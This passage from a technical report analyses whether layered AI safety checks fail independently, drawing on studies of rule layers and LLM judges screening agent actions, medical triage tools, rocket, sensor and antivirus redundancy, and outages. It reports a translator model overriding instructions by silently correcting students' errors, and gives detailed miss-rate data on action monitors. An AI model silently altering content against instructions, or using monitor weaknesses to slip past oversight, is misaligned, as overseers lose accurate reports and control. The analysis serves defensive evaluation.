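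The likely reason is the same feedback that helped the agent write well-formed Lean. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the step as written, so the translator repaired it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. The checker then received a correct step instead of the student's incorrect one.

*FaithformBench* (2026) proposes a test for this silent correction. It alters valid steps so that most become false, translates them, and counts how many translations a prover can still prove. A hospital could test its own system similarly, by putting known errors into safe drafts and checking whether the errors survive translation.

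### When a second specification helps

A second translation can catch mistakes in the first, because a solver can test exactly whether two formal statements are equivalent. This check helps when the translators make different mistakes.

Suppose the hospital's policy says that an adult may receive no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. One model interprets "a day" as a calendar day, and another as any 24-hour period. A solver can show that the two versions differ by finding a case that only one allows, such as 4 grams at 10 p.m. and 4 more at 1 a.m. A pharmacist can then say which version is right. If both models use the calendar day, the solver will report that the versions are equivalent, and a program proved to satisfy them could still permit 8 grams in three hours.

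*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement among repeated translations of a requirement as a sign that the original wording probably has more than one plausible reading. Agreement is weaker evidence. *HyperLogic* (2026) combines separate translations by two models with review by human experts, but warns that shared misinterpretations may remain.

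Adding a second judge of the same translation may help even less. Across all the systems Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of those. The researchers say they do not treat this agreement as independent confirmation.

Another approach is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, formalize the result again, and check that the two formal versions match. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) found that rules that failed this check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. Failing the check is a useful warning sign, but a consistent mistake can still pass. For example, a model that translates "calendar day" back into "a day" may well formalize it as a calendar day again.

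Two translations are more likely to contain different mistakes if they are produced by different methods. *FOL-Proof* (2026) compares a language model's translation with formulas that a fixed procedure derives from a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Because the procedure doesn't work by predicting likely text, it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the model. But grammatical analysis would not reveal that a paracetamol limit should apply to any 24-hour period, since that requires knowledge of pharmacology.

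Concrete test cases can supply that kind of knowledge. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write specifications for 110 programs that came with tests. The tests, with a few additions, exposed every specification defect the researchers identified, including some in programs that had already passed verification. For the hospital, one test with doses at 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. would expose the calendar-day mistake. A pharmacist should write it, because a model that misread the policy could repeat the mistake in its tests.

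## Measurements of assembled stacks

Yang ran every layer on the same set of actions proposed by AI agents. The misses of a rule layer and an LLM judge were almost uncorrelated, but those of two judges were clearly correlated.

### One rule layer and four judges

The rule layer had 174 text patterns. The four LLM judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each layer received the text of a proposed action and returned one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or refer to a human. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions from three collections. The correct verdict was "block" for 560 of these, and a layer missed one if it allowed it or only warned about it. In the table, a referral counts as a catch.

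| | Haiku and Opus judges | Rule layer and Opus judge |
|---|---|---|
| First layer misses | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| Second layer misses | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Both miss, by the product rule | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Both miss, measured | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |

The product rule was off by a factor of nearly five for the two judges but almost exactly right for the mixed pair. No adversary adapted to the layers during the test, so these rates don't apply to someone trying to defeat both checks.

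### The effective number of layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of layers by asking how many equally good, independent layers would have the same joint rate. If $n$ independent layers each miss a share $g$ of cases, all of them miss $g^n$. Setting this equal to the measured joint rate $P$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Real layers have different miss rates, so Yang uses their geometric mean for $g$, which for two layers is $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. If two layers follow the product rule, their joint miss rate is $p_1p_2 = g^2$, so they score exactly 2.

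For the two judges, $g$ is 0.105 and the score is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 = 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third as much as an independent layer would. For the rule layer and Opus, $g$ is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and the score is ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.06. This score is slightly above 2 because the pair shared seven misses, and about eight would be expected if they failed independently. The difference could easily be due to chance.

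(Kohli's effective number of votes answers a different question, about how steady a majority vote is.)

A pair whose misses overlap completely doesn't always score 1. The joint miss rate can't exceed the better layer's own miss rate, so the lowest possible score, which Yang calls the floor, is

$$n_{\text{floor}} = \frac{\ln \min(p_1,p_2)}{\ln g}$$

If one layer misses 10% of cases and the other misses 50%, including all of that 10%, the second layer adds nothing. Here $g$ is 22.4%, and the pair still scores 1.54, which is above 1 only because the first layer misses fewer cases than the average of the two. A score of 1.6 would therefore be poor for this pair, although fairly good for two layers with equal miss rates.

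To allow for this, Yang also rescales each score so that the floor becomes 0, meaning complete overlap, and 2 becomes 1, meaning independence. The two judges have a floor of 1 and a rescaled score of 0.32. The rule layer and Opus have a floor of 1.06 and a rescaled score slightly above 1.

With phi fixed at 0.43, Yang's median for pairs of judges, two layers are equivalent to 1.31 independent layers if each misses 10% of cases, but to only 1.12 if each misses 0.1%.

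### Other judges and other versions

The two pairs in the table were typical. When Yang counted referrals as misses, the six pairs of judges scored 1.22 to 1.44, and the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions. The rule layer with any one judge missed 7 to 14, so adding text patterns to one judge reduced misses more than adding three more judges did.

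Choosing a judge from another company didn't help much. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections, and it scored 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with the other judges and 1.83 with the rule layer.

The separate miss rates were much less stable than this pattern. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service answered 50 of the 112 batches with Opus 4.8, usually without warning. Yang then repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, under somewhat different conditions. With referrals counted as catches, Sonnet 5 missed 95 actions in the main test and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat. But when Yang counted referrals as misses, the pairs of judges again scored low (1.20 to 1.37) and the mixed pairs high (1.88 to 2.18).

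Layers whose misses are nearly independent can still raise false alarms together. On 246 harmless actions, the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms and shared six of them, whereas independent layers would share about one. This overlap is useful because it reduces the total number of harmless actions flagged.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a less favourable result for a different kind of stack. Seven safeguards around a language model did not fail independently, and much of the overlap in their failures came from some requests being harder than others.

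### Where the favourable result weakens

The rule layer's developers had tuned it on one of Yang's three collections and had added rules when cases in another exposed gaps. It missed about 6% of the actions it should have blocked in each of these two collections. In the third, which covered subjects the default rules didn't target, it missed 52.9% (46 of 87).

On those 87 actions, the mixed pairs still scored 1.75 to 2.05. But their floors were 1.54 to 1.73, and there were too few cases to distinguish the mixed pairs from the pairs of judges. Even if the rule layer's misses were independent of a judge's, the rule layer would let through about half of the actions that the judge missed.

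Testing only on familiar cases could easily mislead a designer. Mixed pairs beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons on the collection that had prompted new rules, but in only one of 12 on the unfamiliar collection.

Yang also ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky command-line snippets that another team had collected. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On the scale from complete overlap to independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge fell between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges fell between 0.11 and 0.19. The rule layer and a judge missed the same snippets more often than independence would predict, and snippet difficulty accounted for most of that excess. Even if their failures had been independent, the product rule predicts that both would have missed 47% to 56% of the snippets.

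Even on the pooled collections, failing to detect a correlation doesn't establish independence. Yang had planned a stricter test that required enough confidence that the odds ratio for each mixed pair lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. Three had so little data that they would have failed even with an observed odds ratio of exactly 1, the value for independence. For the rule layer and Opus, seven joint misses in 560 are compatible with a true joint rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the product-rule prediction.

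A second test required phi to be below 0.30. All four mixed pairs passed, but so did a pair of judges, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had said in advance that the test couldn't certify independence if a clearly correlated pair could pass it, and so rejected it. The judges passed because GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions and Sonnet missed 17%. With rates that far apart, phi can't exceed about 0.27, even if Sonnet misses every action that GPT-5.5 misses.

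### How much of the judges' overlap is difficulty

If judges' misses overlap only because some actions are hard for every kind of layer, replacing one judge with a different kind of layer won't help much. Yang tried to measure this by scoring each action's difficulty as the share of other layers that missed it, leaving out the two judges being compared. Yang then checked how much of the overlap remained among actions of similar difficulty.

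When the score came from the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the excess joint misses if referrals counted as catches, and 61.8% if they counted as misses. When Yang added the rule layer to the score, the figures fell to 31.8% and 48.1%. The rule layer's misses are a poor indicator of which actions are hard for a judge, so including them made the score a worse measure of difficulty.

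As with the difficulty function, the answer depends on whose failures define difficulty. The score was also crude because it was based on two other judges and could take only three values. Yang therefore warns against treating the unexplained part of the overlap as evidence that the judges share a faulty mechanism.

### Why better rules added no coverage

Teams usually report how accurate a check is by itself. Yang compared that accuracy with how many extra actions the check caught when added to three judges. The table adds up the results for all four ways to choose three of the four judges, so the same action can count more than once.

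| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Extra catches, referrals as misses | Extra catches, referrals as catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| A weaker set of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

(The miss rates in the table count referrals as misses.)

The extra rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but the stack caught the same actions as before. Nearly all the improvement occurred in the unfamiliar collection, where all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. The set of 50 patterns missed six of every seven actions but caught a few that three judges had missed.

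The imaginary hospital could easily make the same kind of improvement. Suppose its rule checker and LLM judge each miss 100 dangerous drafts in 1,000, and both miss the same 46. The hospital then improves the checker so that it catches 20 more.

If the judge already caught all 20 cases that the checker newly catches, the checker's miss rate falls from 10% to 8% but the joint miss rate stays at 4.6%. Phi rises from 0.40 to 0.47, so the pair becomes more correlated although no miss rate has risen. If the 20 come from the 46 shared misses instead, the checker's miss rate still falls to 8%, and the joint miss rate falls to 2.6%.

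A team that wants its rules to help the stack should therefore start with the cases its judges miss. Yang's example shows that a layer's own accuracy isn't enough to determine how much the layer adds. It doesn't show that improving rules is generally useless, because it involves only one set of extra rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions.

### Counting referrals to a person

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human, while the other judges each referred 2 to 17. If referrals count as catches, it missed only 1.4% of the actions and was by far the best judge, but if they count as misses, it missed 9.8% and was fairly ordinary. Its correlations with the other judges also looked unusually low only when referrals counted as catches.

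Yang found five conclusions that changed depending on whether referrals counted as catches. In all five, counting them favoured the judge that referred most. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but eight of these were referrals.

The definition of a miss also affects the comparison between adding judges and adding different kinds of layer. The four judges together missed 19 actions when referrals to a person counted as misses, but only five when they counted as catches. The rule layer and Opus missed seven under either definition. The four judges would let through fewer dangerous actions than the rule layer and Opus only if the person wrongly approved fewer than one in seven of the 14 referred actions.

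Yang had no data on human reviewers. Referred actions are probably harder than average, so reviewers' error rate on ordinary actions would underestimate their error rate on referred ones.

### A medical stack with weak layers

The largest comparison of mixed medical stacks gave a discouraging result. Basu, Patel and colleagues (*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, 2026) tested 13 tools on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians who couldn't see the tools' outputs found a medical hazard in 165 of the messages. The tools included keyword rules, trained classifiers, a controller trained with a heavy penalty for missing hazards, and language models with and without retrieval.

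The researchers report how often both tools in a pair flagged a hazard, and we can calculate from this how many hazards both missed. Of 165 hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49 and GPT-5.5 flagged 53, including 39 that both flagged. At least one of the two therefore flagged 63 hazards, and both missed the other 102.

| Pair | Each misses | Both miss | Product rule | phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 70%, 68% | 62% | 48% | 0.66 |
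| Action classifier and GPT-5.5 | 58%, 68% | 47% | 39% | 0.33 |
| Keyword rules and a text classifier | 94%, 58% | 56% | 54% | 0.14 |
| Keyword rules and the cautious controller | 94%, 7% | 7% | 6% | 0.07 |

As in Yang's test, the two language models overlapped most and the pairs with rules overlapped least. But the rules missed so many hazards that their near-independence added almost no protection. In the last row, they caught no hazard that the controller missed. The controller's miss rate was low because it flagged most messages, including 91% of the harmless ones.

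Some of the errors that models share may come from similar caution rather than a shared misunderstanding. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) points out that a model asked to sort emergencies, without instructions on how to weigh the two kinds of error, applies its own implicit trade-off. Two equally cautious models could miss the same borderline messages even if both recognized some risk in them.

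Basu and colleagues also tested retrieval, which gave each language model eight similar messages with their correct labels. On scripted cases written by physicians, retrieval raised the share of hazards caught from 81.5% to 100% for Claude and from 85.2% to 100% for GPT-5.5. On the real messages, it lowered the share from 29.7% to 21.8% for Claude and from 32.1% to 26.1% for GPT-5.5. With retrieval, neither model missed any of the 27 scripted hazards, so they had no joint misses. On the real messages, both models must have missed the same hazard in at least 52% of cases, because their miss rates add up to 152%.

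None of the 217 ways of combining the tools' votes caught 80% of hazards while correctly passing 80% of harmless messages. A four-part design based on published guidance for medical AI did not reach both levels either. It combined a safety prompt, a content filter, retrieval and a trained classifier, and raised an alert only if the classifier and the language model both flagged the message. Requiring both flags reduces false alarms, but a hazard goes undetected if either layer misses it, so adding the classifier could only increase the misses.

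The researchers then considered having clinicians review every message flagged by at least two of the 13 tools. This would have caught 155 of the 165 hazards, or 94%, but clinicians would have had to read 88% of all messages. A random 88% of messages would have contained about 88% of the hazards. Among the messages that at most one tool flagged, 4.1% still contained a hazard, half the rate in the full set. These figures assume that clinicians recognize every hazard they see.

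### Stacks where rules make the decision

Other medical systems use a language model to interpret a message and explicit rules to decide what to do, which puts the two in series. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, tested one on 427 real messages to a health charity, 147 of them about emergencies. The system, in which the model extracted the symptoms and a program applied the clinicians' rules, missed 28 emergencies, while a language model with a list of danger signs missed 64.

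The researchers also put the same rules in the language model's instructions and let it decide. This version missed 24, compared with 28 for the symbolic layer, a difference within the margin of error. The clinicians' knowledge therefore accounts for the improvement. Having a program execute the rules exactly made errors easier to trace but added no measurable accuracy. The same model translated each message into English and then extracted the symptoms, so a translation error could carry through to the rules.

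*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger improvement for a system that follows the guidelines telephone nurses use. It chose the right level of care 95% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model alone. The two systems differ in both the medical knowledge available and how they make decisions, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) found a trade-off when a statistical model and structured questions replaced a language model's urgency rating. The output became more consistent, but the triage didn't necessarily become more accurate. The two tools also used different language models, which could explain part of the difference.

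### Recovering another layer's failures

Some studies measure redundancy more directly by counting how many of one layer's failures another layer corrects. *Who labels best?* tested rules that extract findings from radiology reports on blood clots in the lungs. Language models correctly handled a median of about 88% to 92% of the 647 items the rules failed on. A system that sent only those items to a model had a median accuracy score (F1) of 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the rules alone. To get this benefit, a hospital needs a reliable way to tell when the rules have failed.

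How well one language model catches another's mistakes can vary by subject. *Multi AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review* (2026) used a smaller model to look for medical studies that a stronger model had wrongly excluded from a review. Cross-checking recovered 60–75% of the missed studies in some reviews, but only 5–26% in others, where the smaller model usually repeated the stronger model's mistakes.

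Using a different method of checking may reduce shared errors, although the evidence is thin. *Theoria* (2026) compared a verifier that checks reasoning as a series of rewrites with judges that assess a solution as a whole. Depending on the pair of methods, both failed on 14% to 36% of the problems that at least one got wrong. This overlap is low, but higher than the few percent expected if methods with error rates of about 9% failed independently. Only 15 problems caused any errors, so a few cases could change the result.

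The program that combines the layers' verdicts can also fail. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a trained program that combined several detectors of AI-generated images. It did well on one collection and collapsed on another, which the researchers discovered with only 80 images. In addition, no detector had failed to return a score for any of the program's 2,080 images. When the researchers simulated such a failure, the program could return an arbitrary answer with 99.95% confidence. They recommend handling missing scores outside the trained program. They also recommend comparing any stack with its best single member after calibrating that member's scores, a comparison their own stack failed.

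## Records from deployed systems

Yang and Basu's team could run every layer on the same prepared cases. Deployed systems also meet conditions that nobody prepared for, and engineers have sometimes recorded in detail what happened to the redundant layers. The best-documented cases come from rockets, security software and internet infrastructure. Few involve language models, but the systems' designers relied on the same assumption, that a fault in one layer would leave another working.

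### Two identical units on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a backup that the flight computer would switch to if the active unit failed. Their hardware and software were identical.

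*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the rocket's loss to the same conversion error in its active and backup units. Each unit calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and had a much higher horizontal speed early in its flight, so the value was too large. Both units detected the error and shut down, as their specification required. The backup stopped first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond data cycle later.

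The active unit then sent diagnostic data instead of measurements. The flight computer processed this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, which turned the rocket so sharply that it broke up. The units' failure to supply measurements therefore caused the next layer to issue wrong commands.

The calculation that failed was useful only before lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement, which the project left in place on Ariane 5 to keep the software the same on both rockets.

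Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was wrong for horizontal speed on Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the units' requirements, and nobody tested the units on it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem.

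The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but those flights gave no information about the new flight path, on which both units would fail every time.

The two units shared software, a specification, an assumption about the trajectory and the motion they were measuring. Having two was still sensible protection against a broken gyroscope, as the designers intended. The board criticized a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the backup is healthy, but a software error will usually affect both copies. Here, the shutdown rule switched off two units whose hardware was working. The board recommended that such sensors should never stop sending their best available data.

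Different software in the backup might have saved the rocket. But a second team would have worked from the same requirements, which did not include the new trajectory, and could easily have made the same judgment about horizontal speed.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

Automated cars usually have more diverse redundancy than Ariane 5 did. Many combine cameras with radar, which uses radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser pulses. Because these sensors work on different physical principles, it is reasonable to expect their errors to overlap less than those of two copies of one unit. Developers also have reason to hope the errors are independent, because independence would make safety much easier to demonstrate.

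Suppose a developer wants a car that makes dangerous perception errors in fewer than one in 100 million hours of driving. Showing this directly, at 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours without an error. The developer could instead build two separate sensing systems, each failing in one hour in 10,000, and design the car to be in danger only if both fail in the same hour. The product rule gives a combined rate of one hour in 100 million, and testing each system alone would take about 30,000 hours without an error.

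The reduction in testing depends entirely on the product rule. If just 1% of the first system's bad hours are also bad for the second, the joint rate is one in a million, a hundred times the target. Meeting the target requires that no more than one in 10,000 of the first system's bad hours be bad for the second. To show that, a tester would need to collect about 30,000 of the first system's bad hours and find that none were bad for the second. At one bad hour in 10,000, this takes about 300 million hours of driving, which is the test the developer was trying to avoid.

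Testers can shorten the work by seeking out difficult conditions or replaying recordings of one system's failures, but they then need to know how common those conditions are on real roads.

Bad weather is the most obvious reason to expect sensors to fail together. Dense fog scatters both visible light and laser light, so it can impair both a camera and a lidar. Fog affects radar much less, but radar gives a coarser picture. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in dense fog and the rest in clear weather, and a camera and a lidar each miss 20% of obstacles in fog and 0.1% in clear weather. Suppose also that a radar misses 2% in any weather, and that all three sensors fail independently within each kind of weather.

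| Pair | Each misses | Both miss | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 0.3%, 0.3% | 0.040% | 0.0009% |
| Camera and radar | 0.3%, 2% | 0.006% | 0.006% |

The radar is by far the worst sensor on its own, but it complements the camera better than the lidar does. The product rule is off by a factor of about 45 for the camera and lidar, and almost all of their joint misses happen in fog.

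These numbers are invented. Public measurements of how often a car's camera, radar and lidar miss the same object, in good and bad weather, are hard to find. Researchers have worked more on how to obtain them. *Bayesian test design for reliability assessments* presents a way to plan test drives that allows for different environmental conditions and dependence between errors, and it examines what happens when the errors of several sensors are dependent.

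Another difficulty is knowing when a sensor was wrong, since labelling road data is slow. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* tests a method that estimates each sensor's reliability from the readings of redundant sensors. Researchers had previously tried the method only on simulated data, and this paper uses real data. Because the method works without labels, it could let developers learn from whole fleets of cars. But sensors that all miss the same pedestrian agree with each other, so shared errors are the hardest kind for any such method to detect. The test used high-resolution lidar and human labels as its reference, which is sensible in clear weather, but fog could impair the reference lidar in some of the same ways as the sensors under test.

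The case for multiplying sensors' failure rates currently rests more on physics than on counts of joint failures. The sensors work on different physical principles, which is a good reason to expect a low correlation between their failures in many conditions. But it doesn't justify claiming a joint failure rate of one in 100 million, because the sensors still share the road and the weather, and they may share the software that merges their readings.

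### Combining antivirus engines

Antivirus software provides much better data because many companies sell competing products, and researchers can run all of them on the same files.

*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) used 1,599 malicious programs that attackers had sent to honeypots (decoy computers) between February and August 2008. The researchers submitted each program daily, for up to 30 days, to VirusTotal, a web service that checks files with many companies' antivirus engines. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study with 922 programs collected in August 2012. Both teams excluded engines that missed more than 10% of submissions, so that weak engines wouldn't exaggerate the benefit of adding another. In the table, a pair or group counts as catching a program if any of its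 engines does.

| | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines compared | 26 | 35 |
| Single engines that caught everything | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | under 24% |
| Most engines to miss one program on the same day | 14 | 31 |

*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), the fuller analysis of the 2008 data, reports that pairs of engines missed, on average, about a tenth as many submissions as single engines.

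That reduction is still smaller than independent engines would give. Ten of the 26 engines missed between 1% and 10% of submissions, 13 missed between 0.1% and 1%, and three missed less than 0.1%. Even if every engine were at the top of its range, the average miss rate would be 4.4%, and pairs of engines that failed independently would cut misses at least 23-fold.

The reason is the one Eckhardt and Lee gave for separately written programs. At least three-quarters of the malware samples caused practically no misses among the ten best engines, but the hardest samples still escaped these engines at least half the time. Choosing better engines reduced misses on most samples but did little for the hardest ones.

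A single hard case can get past most pairs of engines. In the 2012 data, at least one program got past 31 of the 35 engines on the same day, so both engines missed it in 465 of the 595 possible pairs. A file that nearly every engine accepts might also be harmless or corrupted, like the faulty exam questions that nearly every language model "fails". The 2008 study reduced this risk by including only files that ran successfully on Windows.

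The engines came from different companies, but VirusTotal shares every submitted file with all the companies to help them write new signatures (the patterns that identify known malware). The companies therefore developed their engines partly from the same files, including the ones in the study. On malware that nobody has submitted, the engines might have higher miss rates, and their misses might overlap more.

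Detection also changed from day to day. Some engines stopped recognizing programs they had caught earlier, perhaps because the company had deleted a signature that caused false alarms. In 2012, the Comodo engine did this with 139 of the 922 programs. A pair of engines that catches everything this week could therefore miss some of the same malware next week. A second engine still helped with new malware, because companies took different lengths of time to add a signature and the user was exposed only until the faster company acted.

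Neither study could measure false alarms, because all the files were malicious. An administrator who worries about false alarms might require two engines out of three to agree before blocking a file. In the 2008 data, this rule cut misses to about a fifth of a single engine's, but fewer than 5% of the groups of three caught every file. Both studies also tested only the engines' signature matching, and the full products include other defences.

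### One file that disabled several services

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and the video generator Sora among the affected services, and Claude reportedly had problems too. OpenAI and Anthropic build their models separately, but both relied on Cloudflare. A hospital using one company's language model as a backup for the other's could therefore have lost access to both.

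Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the company uses a trained model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a configuration file that Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends across its whole network. A change to a database's permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features for the model to use, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

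Cloudflare was running two versions of the software that routes its customers' traffic, and the file affected both. The newer version crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots would have blocked many human visitors.

The error pages were a loss of service, and the zero scores were wrong answers. The customers' rules worked as written, but the learned layer had given them a meaningless score. Customers on the older version who didn't use the scores in their rules noticed nothing.

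This difference matters when choosing a backup. If the hospital's assistant returns an error page, a nurse knows to call a pharmacist, and a second assistant on separate infrastructure could take over automatically. If it returns a wrong dose, nothing triggers the switch. Two assistants could have nearly independent outages but highly correlated wrong answers, or the reverse, so a hospital needs to measure the two kinds of failure separately.

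Having two versions of the routing software helped a little. At 13:05 UTC, engineers moved two of Cloudflare's own services onto the older version, which reduced the errors before they fixed the file. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began.

### Outages that only look connected

Cloudflare's status page went down during the same outage. The company hosts it entirely outside its own network, and Prince describes the timing as a coincidence. The timing still misled some engineers into suspecting that an attacker was targeting both systems.

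ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages on the same morning in the United States, 3 September 2026. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC, Grok's at 13:30 and ChatGPT's shortly before 15:00. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" and did not name an outside supplier. As of that day's reports, the companies had not identified a common cause, and the main cloud providers had not announced a major fault. Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge an incident.

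Such an overlap isn't strong evidence of a shared cause when each service often has trouble on its own. If each of the three had an incident on one day in ten, independently of the others, all three would have one on the same day about once every three years. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists several Claude outages in August. A shared supplier that doesn't appear on public status pages could also explain the timing. People who lose one assistant might also all move to another and overload it, although nothing reported that day shows that this happened. The cause would have made no immediate difference to a hospital that had lost both its assistant and the backup, but it matters for predicting how often the two will fail together again.

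News reports often lack the detail needed to tell whether components failed independently or together. Haranas names OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations affected by a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that lasted over 24 hours. The outage also affected Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. But Haranas doesn't specify whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became unavailable or their staff only lost email.

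### Why service records mislead

Accident reports describe cases in which every layer failed. If a hardware fault had stopped one of Ariane 5's units and the backup had taken over, the launch would have succeeded and there would have been no inquiry. Inquiries are very useful for learning how layers can fail together, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

That requires recording near misses too, meaning cases that one layer missed and another caught. People often don't report these because no harm followed. The hospital's rule checker and LLM judge each miss 10% of dangerous drafts. Suppose staff record every dangerous draft that both checks miss, but only a tenth of those that only one misses.

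| Out of 1,000 dangerous drafts | phi = 0 | phi = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks miss | 10 | 46 |
| Exactly one check misses | 180 | 108 |
| Share of recorded failures that are joint, if staff record everything | 5% | 30% |
| The same, if staff record a tenth of near misses | 36% | 81% |

With poor reporting, the independent checks appear to fail together more often than the correlated checks do with full reporting. A collection of accident reports could therefore make layers look much more dependent than they are. The antivirus studies avoid this problem because the researchers recorded every engine's result on every file, but they saw only the malware that reached their honeypots.

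A clean record can instead make the checks look more reliable than they are. Suppose the hospital claims that both checks will miss the same dangerous draft only once in 100,000 dangerous drafts. If they review 1,000 dangerous drafts a year, ten years without a joint miss would still be consistent with a rate as high as about three in 10,000, which is 30 times the claimed rate. Few hospitals would keep the same language model for ten years, so most of that record would come from versions no longer in use.

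## What a safety case can claim from redundancy

Ten years without a joint miss would not justify the hospital's claim of one joint miss in 100,000 dangerous drafts. Its safety case needs better evidence or a weaker claim. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and ties each to evidence. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers often draw this structure as a diagram, for example in Goal Structuring Notation. A table works equally well for a short argument.

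### Where independence enters

Suppose the hospital claims that at most 1% of dangerous drafts get past both its rule checker and its LLM judge.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The rule checker misses 10% of dangerous drafts | A test |
| The judge misses 10% of dangerous drafts | A test |
| A draft reaches a nurse only if both checks pass it | The system's design |
| The test drafts resemble the drafts in use | An assumption |
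| The two checks fail independently | An assumption |
| Both checks miss 10% × 10% = 1% | Multiplication |

Without the fifth row, the table supports a limit of only 10%, so the whole tenfold improvement comes from the independence assumption. Many arguments multiply the layers' failure probabilities without stating this assumption, which makes it easy to overlook. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this multiplication as the basic argument for layering, to be corrected where independence fails. It also objects that "nobody says what a layer is worth".

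Evidence for the fifth row is hard to get. Even Yang's nearly uncorrelated pairs of a rule layer and a judge failed a test designed to provide that evidence.

### What standards and law ask for

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method for calculating how much common-cause hardware failures add to a system's chance of failure (IEC, 2010). Engineers answer questions about factors such as how well the channels are separated, and their score determines a beta factor. The method requires engineers to allow for some shared failures, but it covers only hardware, so it gives no figure for two language models that learned the same mistake.

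ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, calls for an argument about independence. ISO lists the analysis of dependent failures in the scope of Part 9. The safety consultancy exida describes this analysis as a way to find out whether a single event or cause could defeat elements that should be independent.

The analysis affects how strictly engineers must develop each element. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can split a D requirement between two redundant elements that each meet level B, for example, but only if they can show that the elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, each element inherits the original grade.

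AI safety cases could usefully copy that default, though the standard doesn't fit AI errors well. ISO excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, or how well they work when nothing has malfunctioned, from this part of the standard. A camera model that fails to recognize an unusual vehicle may be working as its developers built it. The 2019 paper therefore proposes extending the analysis of dependent failures to technological shortcomings like this.

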